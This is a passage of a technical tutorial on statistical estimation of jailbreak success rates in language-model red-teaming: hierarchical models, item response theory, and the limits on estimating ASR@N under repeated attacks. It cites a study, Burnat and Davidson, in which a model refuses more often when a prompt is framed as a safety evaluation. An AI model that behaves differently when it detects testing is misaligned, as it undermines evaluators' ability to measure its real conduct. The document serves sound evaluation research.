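The test covered four benchmarks of 36 to 64 prompts from the Garak vulnerability scanner and two models with 2.8 billion parameters. The new method reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the clusters. The largest reductions were on a benchmark of requests for terminal control codes, where the estimated success rate for one model fell from 31% to about 26%. Llewellyn and colleagues calculate that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

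These results show that similar prompts can be informative about each other. They are weaker evidence for hierarchical models in general, since none of the competing methods estimated a population distribution. There is no shrinkage between clusters, and pooling within a cluster is complete, so two prompts with similar wording get the same estimate even if one succeeds far more often. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest an extension that would let prompts in the same cluster have different probabilities.

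### Adding harm categories and attack types

Evaluators often know something about each prompt in advance, such as its harm category or the attack template. The beta-binomial model ignores this and moves every estimate towards one overall average. A model on the log-odds scale can use it:

log-odds(p_ij) = μ + u_i + v_c(i) + w_j

Here μ is the overall level, u_i is the effect of prompt i, v_c(i) is the effect of its harm category and w_j is the effect of attack type j. Each of the three sets of effects follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and its own standard deviation, which is estimated along with the effects. Statisticians call these effects *random effects* and the full model a multilevel or mixed-effects model.

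The effects add on the log-odds scale but not as probabilities. If μ = −4, an average prompt has p = 1.8%. A category effect of +1 raises this to 4.7%, and then adding an attack effect of +2 raises it to 27%.

Estimates for single prompts now move towards their category's average, and category averages move towards the overall average. This would matter for Larsen's benchmark, where copyright prompts had a compliance rate of about 46%. After five attempts without a breach, a copyright prompt would still have a higher estimated breach probability than a weapons prompt with the same record, provided the tested model usually refuses weapons prompts.

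The log-odds model is preferable when prompts fall into categories, when the same prompts appear under several attacks, or when the evaluator wants to include temperature or language. If an attack works only on some categories, the model needs an extra term for each combination of attack and category. For one attack and one list of otherwise similar prompts, the beta-binomial model is simpler, and its posteriors have an exact formula. Software usually fits the log-odds model by drawing thousands of samples from its posterior, which has no exact formula, and the analyst then has to check that several independent runs of the sampler agree.

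*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) provides software for such models from the UK AI Security Institute. Its examples concern capabilities rather than refusals. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average of all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains.

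The plain average is correct for someone whose tasks have the same mix as the benchmark, although Luettgau and colleagues describe it as an overestimate. Two domains are too few to show how much domains vary in general, so the priors matter. The prior for the spread between domains had a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds, while the two domains were about 1.8 apart. Thousands of responses can overcome such a prior, but with ten attempts in each of two harm categories, it would remove nearly all of the difference between them.

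They also propose treating two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. This rule would be risky for breach probabilities. In the earlier example, 1 breach in 10 attempts gave an interval of 0.7% to 29%. The interval for a prompt with 40 breaches in 1,000 attempts lies well inside that range, but the prompt with ten attempts could easily have a p several times higher.

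Hierarchical models compare fairly well with simpler methods. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, on tasks for AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount and balance of the data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. NIST found that well-specified mixed-effects models give similar average accuracies to simpler methods but estimate uncertainty more efficiently. However, mixed-effects models need more assumptions, and the analyst can check only some of them.

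With few prompts, those assumptions strongly affect the estimates. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied whether models refuse more often when a prompt is presented as part of a safety evaluation. They used 20 requests, some of them harmless, each in two wordings and three framings. They collected seven responses to each version, or 840 per model. OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59% of the time under the evaluation framing and 48% under a neutral one.

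Burnat and Davidson used ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors for their main analysis, because 20 requests are too few to estimate the spread of a hierarchical model's random effects well. As a check, they also fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model with a random effect for each request. One coefficient measured how much more the evaluation framing raised refusals in OLMo-3-Instruct than in the base model it was trained from. The estimate was 0.48 (95% interval about 0 to 0.96) in the ordinary regression and 0.67 (0.39 to 0.94) in the hierarchical model.

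The second interval is little more than half as wide as the first, although the data are the same. Burnat and Davidson attribute this partly to the model's assumptions and partly to an approximation that understates the uncertainty. Another likely reason is that the model allowed the refusal rate to vary between requests, but not the effect of the framing. The two coefficients also measure slightly different things. The hierarchical one measures the change for a given request, while the other measures the change in the average over requests, which is generally smaller on the log-odds scale.

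### When the population model is wrong

Shrinkage helps only if the assumed population distribution is roughly right. Feng and colleagues checked the beta distribution on 159 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, using three attack methods, two target models and two judges. In 9 of the 12 combinations, their tests found no significant mismatch between the fitted model and the observed counts. They attribute the other three results to borderline tests or to too many prompts with rates near 0 or 1. The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 and β from 0.44 to 16.16, so a beta distribution fitted to one attack and judge may be quite wrong for another.

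The beta distribution may fit poorly if some prompts never breach, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. It gives p = 0 no probability, which implies that every prompt would eventually breach. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of prompts has p = 0 and the rest follow a beta distribution. With π = 0.5 and the α and β from the example, a prompt with no breaches in ten attempts has a 63% chance of belonging to the unbreakable group. After 100 attempts without a breach, the chance is still only 79%. Whether such a prompt is truly unbreakable makes little difference for a single attempt, but a large difference when an evaluator uses the fitted distribution to forecast ASR@N for large N.

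The breach probabilities can also have two peaks, for example near 0.02 and 0.6 if a model refuses nearly all requests in most harm categories but answers about 60% of those in one other category. A beta distribution can't fit this shape because it can have two peaks only at 0 and 1. Fitting one to all the prompts would put too many of them between the two groups and move estimates from both groups towards the middle. If the harm category explains the two groups, adding it to the log-odds model may solve the problem. Otherwise, the analyst can use a mixture of two beta distributions.

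The most worrying error for safety is to shrink a rare dangerous prompt's estimate so far that the prompt looks safe. In Burnat and Davidson's data for OLMo-3-Instruct, one request accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful responses. Its rate was 69% (29 of 42 responses), compared with about 2% for the other 19 requests combined. With 42 responses, shrinkage would have little effect, and the estimate under the Beta(0.4, 4) population would be 63%. But if the evaluator had collected only three responses and two were harmful, the estimate would be 32%.

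The problem is worse if the other prompts are all very safe. Suppose the fitted population is Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, and one prompt breaches in all three of its attempts. Its posterior mean is only 4 / 103, or 3.9%. The raw counts reveal the problem, because only about 6 prompts in a million would breach three times out of three under this population. The evaluator should check the raw counts as well as the posterior means, and run more attempts on prompts whose counts are very unlikely under the fitted population. It also helps to change the population model slightly. If 1% of prompts have p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rest follow Beta(1, 99), the estimate for the same prompt rises to about 80%.

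## How does item response theory separate a prompt's difficulty from a model's robustness?

A beta-binomial model uses the results of one language model at a time, so it can miss useful evidence from other models. In the invented table of Models X and Y, Model X had no breaches on Prompt 1 or Prompt 3, so a beta-binomial model of Model X would give both prompts the same estimated breach probability. But Model Y had one breach on Prompt 1 and none on Prompt 3, which is weak evidence that Prompt 1 is riskier for Model X too. Item response theory (IRT) uses the whole table to estimate a difficulty for each prompt and a robustness for each model.

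### From exams to harmful prompts

IRT comes from educational testing, where a raw score depends on both the student's ability and the exam's difficulty. A student who answers 60% of the questions correctly may be a good student who took a hard exam or a weaker one who took an easy exam. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch wanted to measure people without reference to the population that took the test. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (1966), he assumed that the odds of a correct answer are the product of the person's ability and the item's easiness. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, or into a difference if difficulty replaces easiness.

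Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply this framework to safety benchmarks by treating a safe response to a prompt as a correct answer. The Rasch model is then:

P(safe) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The breach probability is p = 1 − σ(θ − b), where θ is the language model's robustness, b is the prompt's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. When θ = b, the breach probability is 50%. A "difficult" prompt is therefore one that often draws unsafe responses even from fairly robust models.

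Under the Rasch model, the odds of a breach differ between two language models by the same factor on every prompt. If their robustness differs by 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. A prompt that breaches the more robust model 1% of the time then breaches the other 7% of the time, and a breach rate of 50% on the more robust model corresponds to 88% on the other.

The separation of difficulty from robustness relies on a cancellation. Take two prompts with difficulties b₁ and b₂, and suppose a model responds safely to exactly one of them. Write D for (1 + e^(θ − b₁)) · (1 + e^(θ − b₂)). The two ways this can happen have probabilities

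P(safe on the first, breach on the second) = e^(θ − b₁) / D

P(breach on the first, safe on the second) = e^(θ − b₂) / D

Dividing one by the other leaves e^(b₂ − b₁), which doesn't depend on θ. If b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, and exactly one of the two prompts causes a breach, it is the second prompt 73% of the time. Robust models rarely breach on either prompt, but this percentage is the same for them as for weak models. An evaluator can therefore estimate the difference in difficulty by counting, across models, how often each prompt is the only one to cause a breach, without knowing how robust any model is. Rasch also used this to check the statistical model. If an analyst splits the respondents into groups, the ratio should be the same in every group, apart from chance.

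With a longer list of prompts, a similar cancellation shows that once the difficulties are known, the total number of safe responses contains all the information about θ, so knowing which prompts caused the breaches adds nothing. For models tested equally often on the same prompts, the Rasch model thus gives the same ranking as the pooled rate. If the Rasch model is right, the pooled rate loses no information about a language model's overall robustness, although it doesn't show how the prompts differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, also gives the converse, that if the chance of a safe response depends only on θ − b and the total contains all the information about θ, the curve has to be logistic.

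### Adding discrimination

The Rasch model has only one shape of curve, which each prompt's difficulty moves left or right. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) also gives each prompt a discrimination a, which controls how steep its curve is:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), so p = 1 − σ(a(θ − b))

The difficulty b is still the robustness at which breaches and safe responses are equally likely. Near that point, a small increase in θ lowers the breach probability by about a/4 times the increase.

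Consider a steep prompt with a = 2 and b = 0, and a flat prompt with a = 0.5 and b = −1. Their breach probabilities for four models are:

| Robustness θ | Steep prompt | Flat prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

The steep prompt is riskier for weak models and the flat prompt is riskier for robust ones, with the curves crossing at θ = 1/3. For the most robust model in the table, the flat prompt is nearly 50 times as likely to cause a breach. A single ranking by difficulty would get this wrong, because the steep prompt has the higher b and would rank first for every model. A developer of a robust model should therefore use the predicted breach probabilities at that model's θ, not b alone.

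The 2PL also changes how breaches count towards robustness. The best summary of a model's responses is now the total of safe responses weighted by a, rather than the plain total, so a safe response to the steep prompt counts four times as much as one to the flat prompt. Two models with the same pooled rate can therefore get different values of θ. This is sensible for estimating a common trait, but θ doesn't measure expected harm, because a breach on a flat prompt hardly lowers it even if the response is just as dangerous.

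Psychometricians disagree about whether adding the discrimination parameter *a* improves the model. *Descriptive and explanatory item response models* (Wilson and De Boeck, 2004) contrasts two traditions. The prescriptive tradition keeps the Rasch model because its comparisons between people do not depend on the items, while the empirical tradition changes the model to fit the data. More items fail to fit under the prescriptive approach. Test designers can replace them, but an evaluator who discarded misfitting jailbreak prompts might discard the ones on which robust models fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 2PL because discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark they analysed.

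### Estimating the parameters

The analyst observes only the scores and has to estimate θ for every model and a and b for every prompt. *Marginal maximum likelihood* does this in two stages. It treats each model's θ as a draw from a standard normal distribution with density φ and averages over its possible values, much as the beta-binomial fit averages over p. If model m has k_mj breaches in n attempts at prompt j, the likelihood is, up to a constant:

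L = Π_m ∫ Π_j P_j(θ)^(n − k_mj) · (1 − P_j(θ))^(k_mj) · φ(θ) dθ

P_j(θ) is the probability of a safe response to prompt j at robustness θ. The likelihood now depends only on the prompts' parameters. A standard algorithm, which Bock and Aitkin published in 1981, starts from a guess at these parameters and computes how plausible each value of θ is for each model. It then refits every prompt's curve, weighted by those plausibilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Fixing the mean and spread of θ also sets the scale, because adding one constant to every θ and b would leave all the probabilities unchanged. In the second stage, the analyst holds the prompts' parameters fixed and estimates each model's θ from its own responses.

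The formula multiplies the probabilities for different prompts because it assumes *local independence*. This means that once θ, a and b are known, a breach on one prompt does not make a breach on another more likely. Breaches on different prompts can still be correlated across a set of models, since weak models fail more often on most prompts. Near-copies of one prompt would violate the assumption if a model that fails on one copy tends to fail on the others for a reason unrelated to its general robustness.

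AI evaluations have many prompts but few models, whereas human exams often have thousands of test-takers. With so few models, a prompt's discrimination, a, is hard to estimate. If a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly, with every robust model safe and every weak one unsafe, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimate of a grows without limit. To prevent this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors that favour moderate values. They tested the priors by splitting their models in half, fitting each half separately and selecting the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, these prompts kept 28% of their discrimination in the second half without the priors and 68% with them.

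Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed prompts on which all models had the same score, because such prompts cannot distinguish between models. An evaluator who wants a breach probability for every prompt should keep them. A prompt with no breaches still has an unknown breach probability p, and a prior on its difficulty b keeps the estimate of b finite.

A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on all the parameters and estimates them together. Sampling from the posterior can be slow when there are many responses. Zhang and colleagues had 1.9 million responses and used variational inference, which searches for a simpler distribution close to the posterior. This is faster than sampling but often understates the uncertainty.

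### Predicting a new model's breaches

Once an evaluator has estimated a and b for a set of prompts, a few responses from a new model are enough to predict its breach probability on all of them. Suppose the set contains the steep prompt, the flat prompt and a third prompt with a = 1.5 and b = 1. The evaluator sends the new model only the steep prompt, five times, and observes one breach. With a standard normal prior, the most plausible θ is the one that maximises

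φ(θ) · σ(2θ)⁴ · (1 − σ(2θ))

The maximum is at θ = 0.54. Putting this value into each prompt's curve gives a breach probability of 25% for the steep prompt, 32% for the flat prompt and 67% for the third, although the new model was never given the last two.

The predictions are still imprecise after five responses. An approximate 95% interval for θ runs from −0.4 to 1.4, which gives breach probabilities of 23% to 42% for the flat prompt and 34% to 88% for the third prompt. The flat prompt's interval is narrower because its breach probability is similar for all models. Both intervals assume that a and b are exactly right and that the new model has no unusual weaknesses.

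Under the 2PL, the *Fisher information* a² · P(safe) · (1 − P(safe)) measures how much a response to a prompt helps in estimating θ. At θ = 0.54, one response to the steep prompt provides about as much information as 14 responses to the flat prompt. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for adaptive testing, in which the software updates θ after each response and then picks the most informative remaining prompt. This ranks models efficiently but is less suitable for finding a robust model's weak points, because it would rarely select flat prompts, which can be the riskiest ones for such a model.

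Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a later chapter of the same textbook, recommends building banks of adversarial prompts with known parameters, so that evaluators can score new models without estimating the parameters again. Such a bank can go out of date if a developer trains a model to refuse its prompts. The model's θ will then look high, and predictions for prompts outside the bank will be too optimistic.

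### IRT as a mixed-effects regression

The Rasch model is a hierarchical model in another notation. Writing it for breaches and separating out the averages gives

log-odds(p_mj) = μ + u_j − r_m

where μ is the average difficulty minus the average robustness, u_j is how far prompt j's difficulty lies above average, and r_m is how far model m's robustness lies above average. If u_j and r_m both follow normal distributions with mean 0, this is a mixed-effects logistic regression with random effects for prompts and for language models. The only new element, compared with a log-odds model for a single language model, is r_m. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues, in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* (2011), accordingly fit IRT models with general-purpose regression software.

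Partial pooling now works in two directions. The estimate for Model X on Prompt 1 depends on Model X's results on other prompts, through r_m, and on other models' results on Prompt 1, through u_j. This is how Model Y's single breach raises the estimate for Model X. With fewer models, there is less data on each prompt, so the estimate of u_j stays closer to zero.

In education, analysts often treat only the people as random and give each item a fixed parameter, as Wilson and De Boeck do. This works well when many students take a short test. Jailbreak tables usually have far more prompts than models, which is a good reason to treat the prompt effects as random too.

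The 2PL differs slightly because it multiplies θ by a, and both are unknown. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the same regression with a random slope for each prompt. But ordinary regression software fits slopes on measured variables, so the 2PL usually needs dedicated IRT or Bayesian software.

### Quirks of particular models on particular prompts

IRT gets its predictive power from a strong restriction. If Zhang and colleagues had fitted a plain 2PL to their 61 model configurations and 3,150 prompts, it would have described 192,150 breach probabilities with only 6,361 parameters. Once θ, a and b are fixed, the 2PL gives each model-prompt pair exactly one p. It cannot represent a generally robust language model that fails on one particular request, or a weak one that refuses a request because its developer patched it. More attempts on that pair would make the error in the predicted p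 clearer but would not remove it, because the fitted curve must also suit all the other models and prompts.

Both the Rasch model and the 2PL rank language models in the same order on every prompt, provided a is positive, but real results can violate this. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter models whose totals on 5,761 reasoning questions differ by only seven correct answers. One was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. No choice of θ can reproduce both results. These are capability questions, but one model may likewise be safer on fraud prompts and another on weapons prompts.

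The direct remedy is an interaction term, an extra effect e_mj for each combination of model and prompt:

log-odds(p_mj) = μ + u_j − r_m + e_mj

If the plain model predicts a breach probability of 5% and e_mj = 2, the true probability is 28%. With a normal distribution for e_mj, partial pooling moves each cell's estimate towards the prediction from its row and column. Estimating the typical size of these effects requires repeated attempts, because a surprising breach in a single response could be due to either e_mj or chance.

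Luo and colleagues model the interaction with fewer parameters by placing every language model and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtracting the distance between them from the log-odds of success. If θ − b = 1, a language model has a 73% chance of success on an item at distance 0 and a 27% chance at distance 2. Items that are unexpectedly hard for the same language models end up near each other. Estimating two coordinates for each model and item requires far less data than estimating a separate effect for every model-item pair, but the coordinates capture only patterns that several models or items share.

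The terms that Zhang and colleagues added for language are interactions too. Their full model is

P(safe) = σ(a_j[(θ_m + δ_mL) − (b_j + γ_L + τ_jL)])

For language L, γ_L is the general shift in difficulty, δ_mL is the change in model m's robustness, and τ_jL is the extra difficulty of prompt j. The prior on τ keeps most of these values near zero but allows a few to be large. All three terms are zero in English, the reference language, so the formula reduces to the plain 2PL. The formula can therefore represent a prompt that is unusually dangerous in Swahili, but not one that is unusually dangerous for a single model in English.

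### Several traits, graded scores and prompt features

Multidimensional IRT gives each language model more than one trait. With two traits, the formula becomes P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d), where a₁ and a₂ are the prompt's discriminations on each trait and d sets its overall difficulty. The traits might be robustness to plain requests and robustness to disguised ones. With d = 0, a model with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0 has a 12% breach probability on a prompt that depends only on the first trait (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0) and 50% on one that depends only on the second (a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1). For a model with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 2, these probabilities are reversed. The ranking of models can therefore change between types of prompt, but the traits don't capture a model's unusual behavior on a single prompt.

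Graded models use scores with more than two levels, such as full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. The graded response model gives a prompt one threshold for each step up the scale. With a = 1 and thresholds at −1 and 1, a model with θ = 1 has a 12% chance of full compliance, 38% of partial compliance and 50% of refusal. Zhang and colleagues had five-level scores but reduced them to safe and unsafe, because most scores were at the extremes and the graded version ranked models almost identically. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) extends IRT by combining 0-or-1 scores with response probabilities on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

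An analyst can also predict difficulty from a prompt's features, much as the log-odds model for a single language model used harm categories and attack types:

b_j = c + β₁X_j1 + β₂X_j2 + … + ε_j

The X values are the features, the β values are their effects and ε_j is the part of the difficulty that the features do not explain. Wilson and De Boeck call such models item explanatory. Their version has no ε_j, so prompts with the same features have the same difficulty, which is unrealistic for jailbreaks. With features, the analyst can estimate b for a prompt that has not been tested on any model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes a similar approach that predicts the parameters of both new items and new models.

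### Two readings of the probability

Suppose an IRT model gives a breach probability of 27% for models with θ = 1 on the flat prompt. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, distinguishes two readings of such a number. In the *stochastic subject* reading, each model with θ = 1 breaches on 27% of its attempts. In the *random sampling* reading, 27% is the chance that a model drawn at random from those with θ = 1 breaches, which could be true even if 27% of these models breached every time and the rest never did.

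Both readings predict the same data when each model responds once, but they differ sharply when an attacker can retry. After ten independent attempts, the stochastic subject reading gives a 96% chance of at least one breach on any model with θ = 1. In the extreme random sampling case, the chance for a randomly chosen model stays at 27%. This resembles the contrast between cases A and B, except that here the models vary instead of the prompts.

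In intermediate cases, models with the same θ may have different breach probabilities on the flat prompt, with an average of 27%. The interaction term e_mj describes these differences. If it is always zero, the stochastic subject reading is correct, and if it varies very widely, each model breaches nearly always or nearly never.

Psychologists can't directly estimate a person's probability of answering an item correctly by asking it repeatedly, because people remember questions. Rasch noted that results on intelligence tests improved with repetition and that test-takers would soon recognise the items. He therefore had to assume that each probability splits into a personal factor and an item factor, an assumption he called "rather bold". Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), point out that testing whether probabilities within a person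 match proportions between people would require brainwashing the person after each attempt. They consider the link little more than an article of faith.

A language model has no memory of earlier attempts if each one starts a new conversation, so the evaluator can send the flat prompt 200 times to each of several models with nearly the same θ. If the stochastic subject reading is correct, nearly all the observed breach rates should lie between 21% and 33%. Rates near 0% for some models and 100% for others would support the extreme random sampling case.

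Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the Rasch model's structure is an assumption for people but can be tested for AI systems. For example, suppose 1,000 attempts for each pairing of model and prompt give one model breach rates of 5% on the first prompt and 20% on the second, and give a second model 20% on the first prompt. The Rasch model then predicts a rate of about 54% for the second model on the second prompt. A measured rate of 10% would refute both the Rasch model and the 2PL, because the order of the two models' breach rates would differ between prompts.

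Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per cell at temperature 0, where repeated responses usually agree. Their fitted probabilities therefore mostly describe how often similarly robust models respond safely, not how often one model would do so over repeated attempts. Inserting such a probability into 1 − (1 − p)^N could greatly overstate the risk from retries. Stanford AIMS Lab equates a prompt's success probability over repeated attempts with the IRT probability, which is correct only if the stochastic subject reading holds and there are no quirks. Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses per cell, which allows at least a rough check of both conditions.

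## What can the data identify, and what can they not?

A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. An evaluator who sends a model an unlimited number of new prompts, once each, will learn the average breach probability exactly but nothing about how the probability varies between prompts. Learning about that variation requires either repeated attempts at the same prompts or an extra assumption.

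### Each attempt adds one moment

The *moments* of the population distribution are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on over the prompts. With two attempts on a randomly drawn prompt, the possible results have these probabilities:

P(2 breaches) = E[p²]

P(1 breach) = 2(E[p] − E[p²])

P(0 breaches) = 1 − 2E[p] + E[p²]

Only the first two moments appear. With n attempts, the highest power of p is p^n, so the probabilities of the breach counts depend only on the first n moments of the distribution. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) estimates the j-th of these moments from the counts by taking every possible group of j attempts at an item and computing the share in which all j succeeded. For a prompt with k breaches in n attempts, this share is C(k, j) / C(n, j), and its average over the prompts is an unbiased estimate of the moment.

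With one attempt per prompt, the data therefore identify only the mean breach probability. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) gives a simple example in which half the population has one probability and half has another. Raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount does not change the distribution of single-attempt data. If half the prompts have p = 0.01 and half have p = 0.03, the results look the same as if every prompt had p = 0.02.

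A second attempt at each task adds information about how much the success probability varies across tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this variance equals the covariance between two attempts at the same task.

Sometimes two attempts per prompt determine the whole distribution. If the mean is 0.02, the second moment reaches its minimum of 0.0004 only when every prompt has p = 0.02, and its maximum of 0.02 only when every p is 0 or 1. Tian and colleagues found a real case near the minimum in Norwegian Kennel Club data on about 8,000 litters of puppies. Across litters, the chance that a puppy is male had a mean of about 0.497 and a second moment of about 0.249, so that chance must be close to one half in nearly all litters.

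### Two worlds with the same counts

Most populations lie between these limits, and for them two attempts per prompt leave much about the distribution of p undetermined. In World A, a fifth of the prompts have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0. In World B, p follows a Beta(0.225, 11.025) distribution.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of p | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean of p² | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| No breach in two attempts | 96.2% | 96.2% |
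| One breach in two attempts | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Two breaches in two attempts | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Prompts with p above 0 | 20% | 100% |
| ASR@100 | 20% | 41% |

An evaluator with two attempts per prompt could not tell which world the model is in, even after testing a million prompts. But a patient attacker would breach twice as many prompts in World B. The worlds also differ in the share of prompts that could ever breach. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) lists the equivalent for reasoning, the share of problems a model can ever solve, among the quantities that interest researchers.

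The two worlds also give different estimates for single prompts. A prompt that breaches in both attempts has p = 0.1 with certainty in World A but a posterior mean of 0.17 in World B. In general, the posterior mean after n attempts depends on moment n + 1 of the population distribution, which n attempts per prompt do not determine. Part of the shrinkage in a hierarchical model therefore always comes from the assumed shape of the population.

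World A has the lowest ASR@100 compatible with these two moments. The highest compatible ASR@100 is 84%, in a population where 0.17% of prompts always breach and all the others have p = 0.018. One attempt per prompt would have left a range of 2% to 87%, so the second attempt mainly rules out low values. A third attempt would identify World A, because no other population has the same first three moments. In World B, it would narrow the range of ASR@100 to 21–65%. In practice, a third attempt would provide little evidence, because all three attempts would breach on only 2 prompts in 10,000 in World A and 3.4 in World B.

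### Assuming a shape

According to *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021), the usual remedy is to assume that the distribution is a beta or has a limited number of distinct values. A beta distribution has two parameters, so two attempts per prompt are enough to determine it. But fitting a beta to World A's data would give World B's distribution, which predicts an ASR@100 of 41% when the true value is 20%. Because that distribution would match the counts perfectly, no test of fit could reveal the error from two attempts per prompt.

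If the analyst assumes G groups of prompts instead, there are G breach probabilities and G − 1 group shares to estimate. These 2G − 1 unknowns require at least 2G − 1 attempts per prompt, and *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits Henry Teicher with proving that this number is also sufficient. Two groups therefore need three attempts. For example, World A and the population with an ASR@100 of 84% both have two groups, and the analyst can't distinguish them with only two attempts per prompt.

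An analyst can also search all possible distributions for the one that best fits the counts, without assuming a shape. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove that this method is about as accurate as any method can be when there are many more items than attempts per item. But many distributions can fit equally well, and the software returns only one. Some error would remain even with unlimited items. Tian and colleagues measure it as the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true distribution. With n attempts per item, this distance is more than 1/(4n) for the least favourable populations, or 0.025 with ten attempts. The distance is smaller for populations with nearly all p close to 0, but an error much smaller than 0.025 can still matter for ASR@100.

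### ASR@N without assumptions

ASR@N depends on the average of (1 − p)^N, which contains powers of p up to N. An evaluator can therefore estimate it without assuming a shape as long as N is at most n. For a prompt with k breaches in n attempts, the standard estimate is the share of all groups of N attempts that contain at least one breach:

1 − C(n − k, N) / C(n, N)

With 3 breaches in 10 attempts and N = 5, the unbiased estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Substituting the raw rate of 0.3 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 83%, and this method underestimates on average. The benchmark's ASR@N is the average of the unbiased estimates across prompts.

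The formula fails when N exceeds n, because there are no groups of N attempts to count. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a theorem by Kolmogorov to show that no unbiased estimator exists for these larger N, because a function of p has an unbiased estimator from n attempts only if it is a polynomial of degree n or less. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, also rule out a biased estimator that approaches the true value as the number of prompts grows. For every N above n, they construct two populations with identical counts but different values of ASR@N, so no estimator can be right about both. Predicting results for large N therefore requires a further assumption, such as the beta distribution that Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

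Without such an assumption, an evaluator can still report a range. If q is the share of prompts with no breach in n attempts, the share with no breach in N attempts lies between q^(N/n) and q. For example, if 20% of prompts breach within 10 attempts, ASR@100 is between 20% and 89% (1 − 0.8^10). The full set of counts usually gives a narrower range.

Singh and Singh calculated such ranges for four combinations of model and benchmark in mathematics and programming, using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. Each range covered the possible shares of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given only 16 attempts per problem but unlimited problems of the same kind. The highest possible share was 1.5 times the lowest in one combination and over 2,600 times the lowest in another. A large ratio can still mean a small difference in percentage points if nearly all problems end up solved.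 With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to about 3% of the unsolved share for two of the combinations and almost to a single value for a third. The third range was so narrow because one problem had a success probability of 0.0013 and all the others were above 0.2.

These limits apply when the evaluator adds prompts but keeps n fixed. If the evaluator instead adds attempts on a fixed list of prompts, each prompt's raw breach rate approaches its true p. Enough attempts would determine ASR@N at any N for that list, but not for new prompts. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

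### The zero point and unit of robustness

IRT has a more harmless kind of ambiguity. In the 2PL, the log-odds of a safe response are a(θ − b). An analyst can choose any number c and any positive number s, and replace the parameters with

θ′ = sθ + c, b′ = sb + c, a′ = a / s

without changing any probability. Suppose θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 2, so that the log-odds are 2 and the breach probability is 12%. With s = 2 and c = 3, the new values are θ′ = 5, b′ = 3 and a′ = 1, and the log-odds are again 2. The data cannot favour one version over the other, so the analyst has to fix a zero point and a unit by convention. In the Rasch model, setting a = 1 already fixes the unit, and only the zero point remains.

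Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the common convention that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, so a robustness of 1 is one standard deviation above the average of the models in the study. If the analyst adds ten very robust models and refits, the older models' θ will fall even though their responses have not changed. For the same reason, θ values from separate studies are comparable only if the studies share a scale. Breach probabilities avoid this problem because they are the same under every convention.

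### Prompts that every model refuses

Some parameters have no finite estimate. If every model refuses a prompt in every attempt, lowering the prompt's difficulty b always improves the fit, so the best estimate is minus infinity. The estimate is plus infinity for a prompt that breaches every model in every attempt, and a model that is never breached has an infinite robustness estimate.

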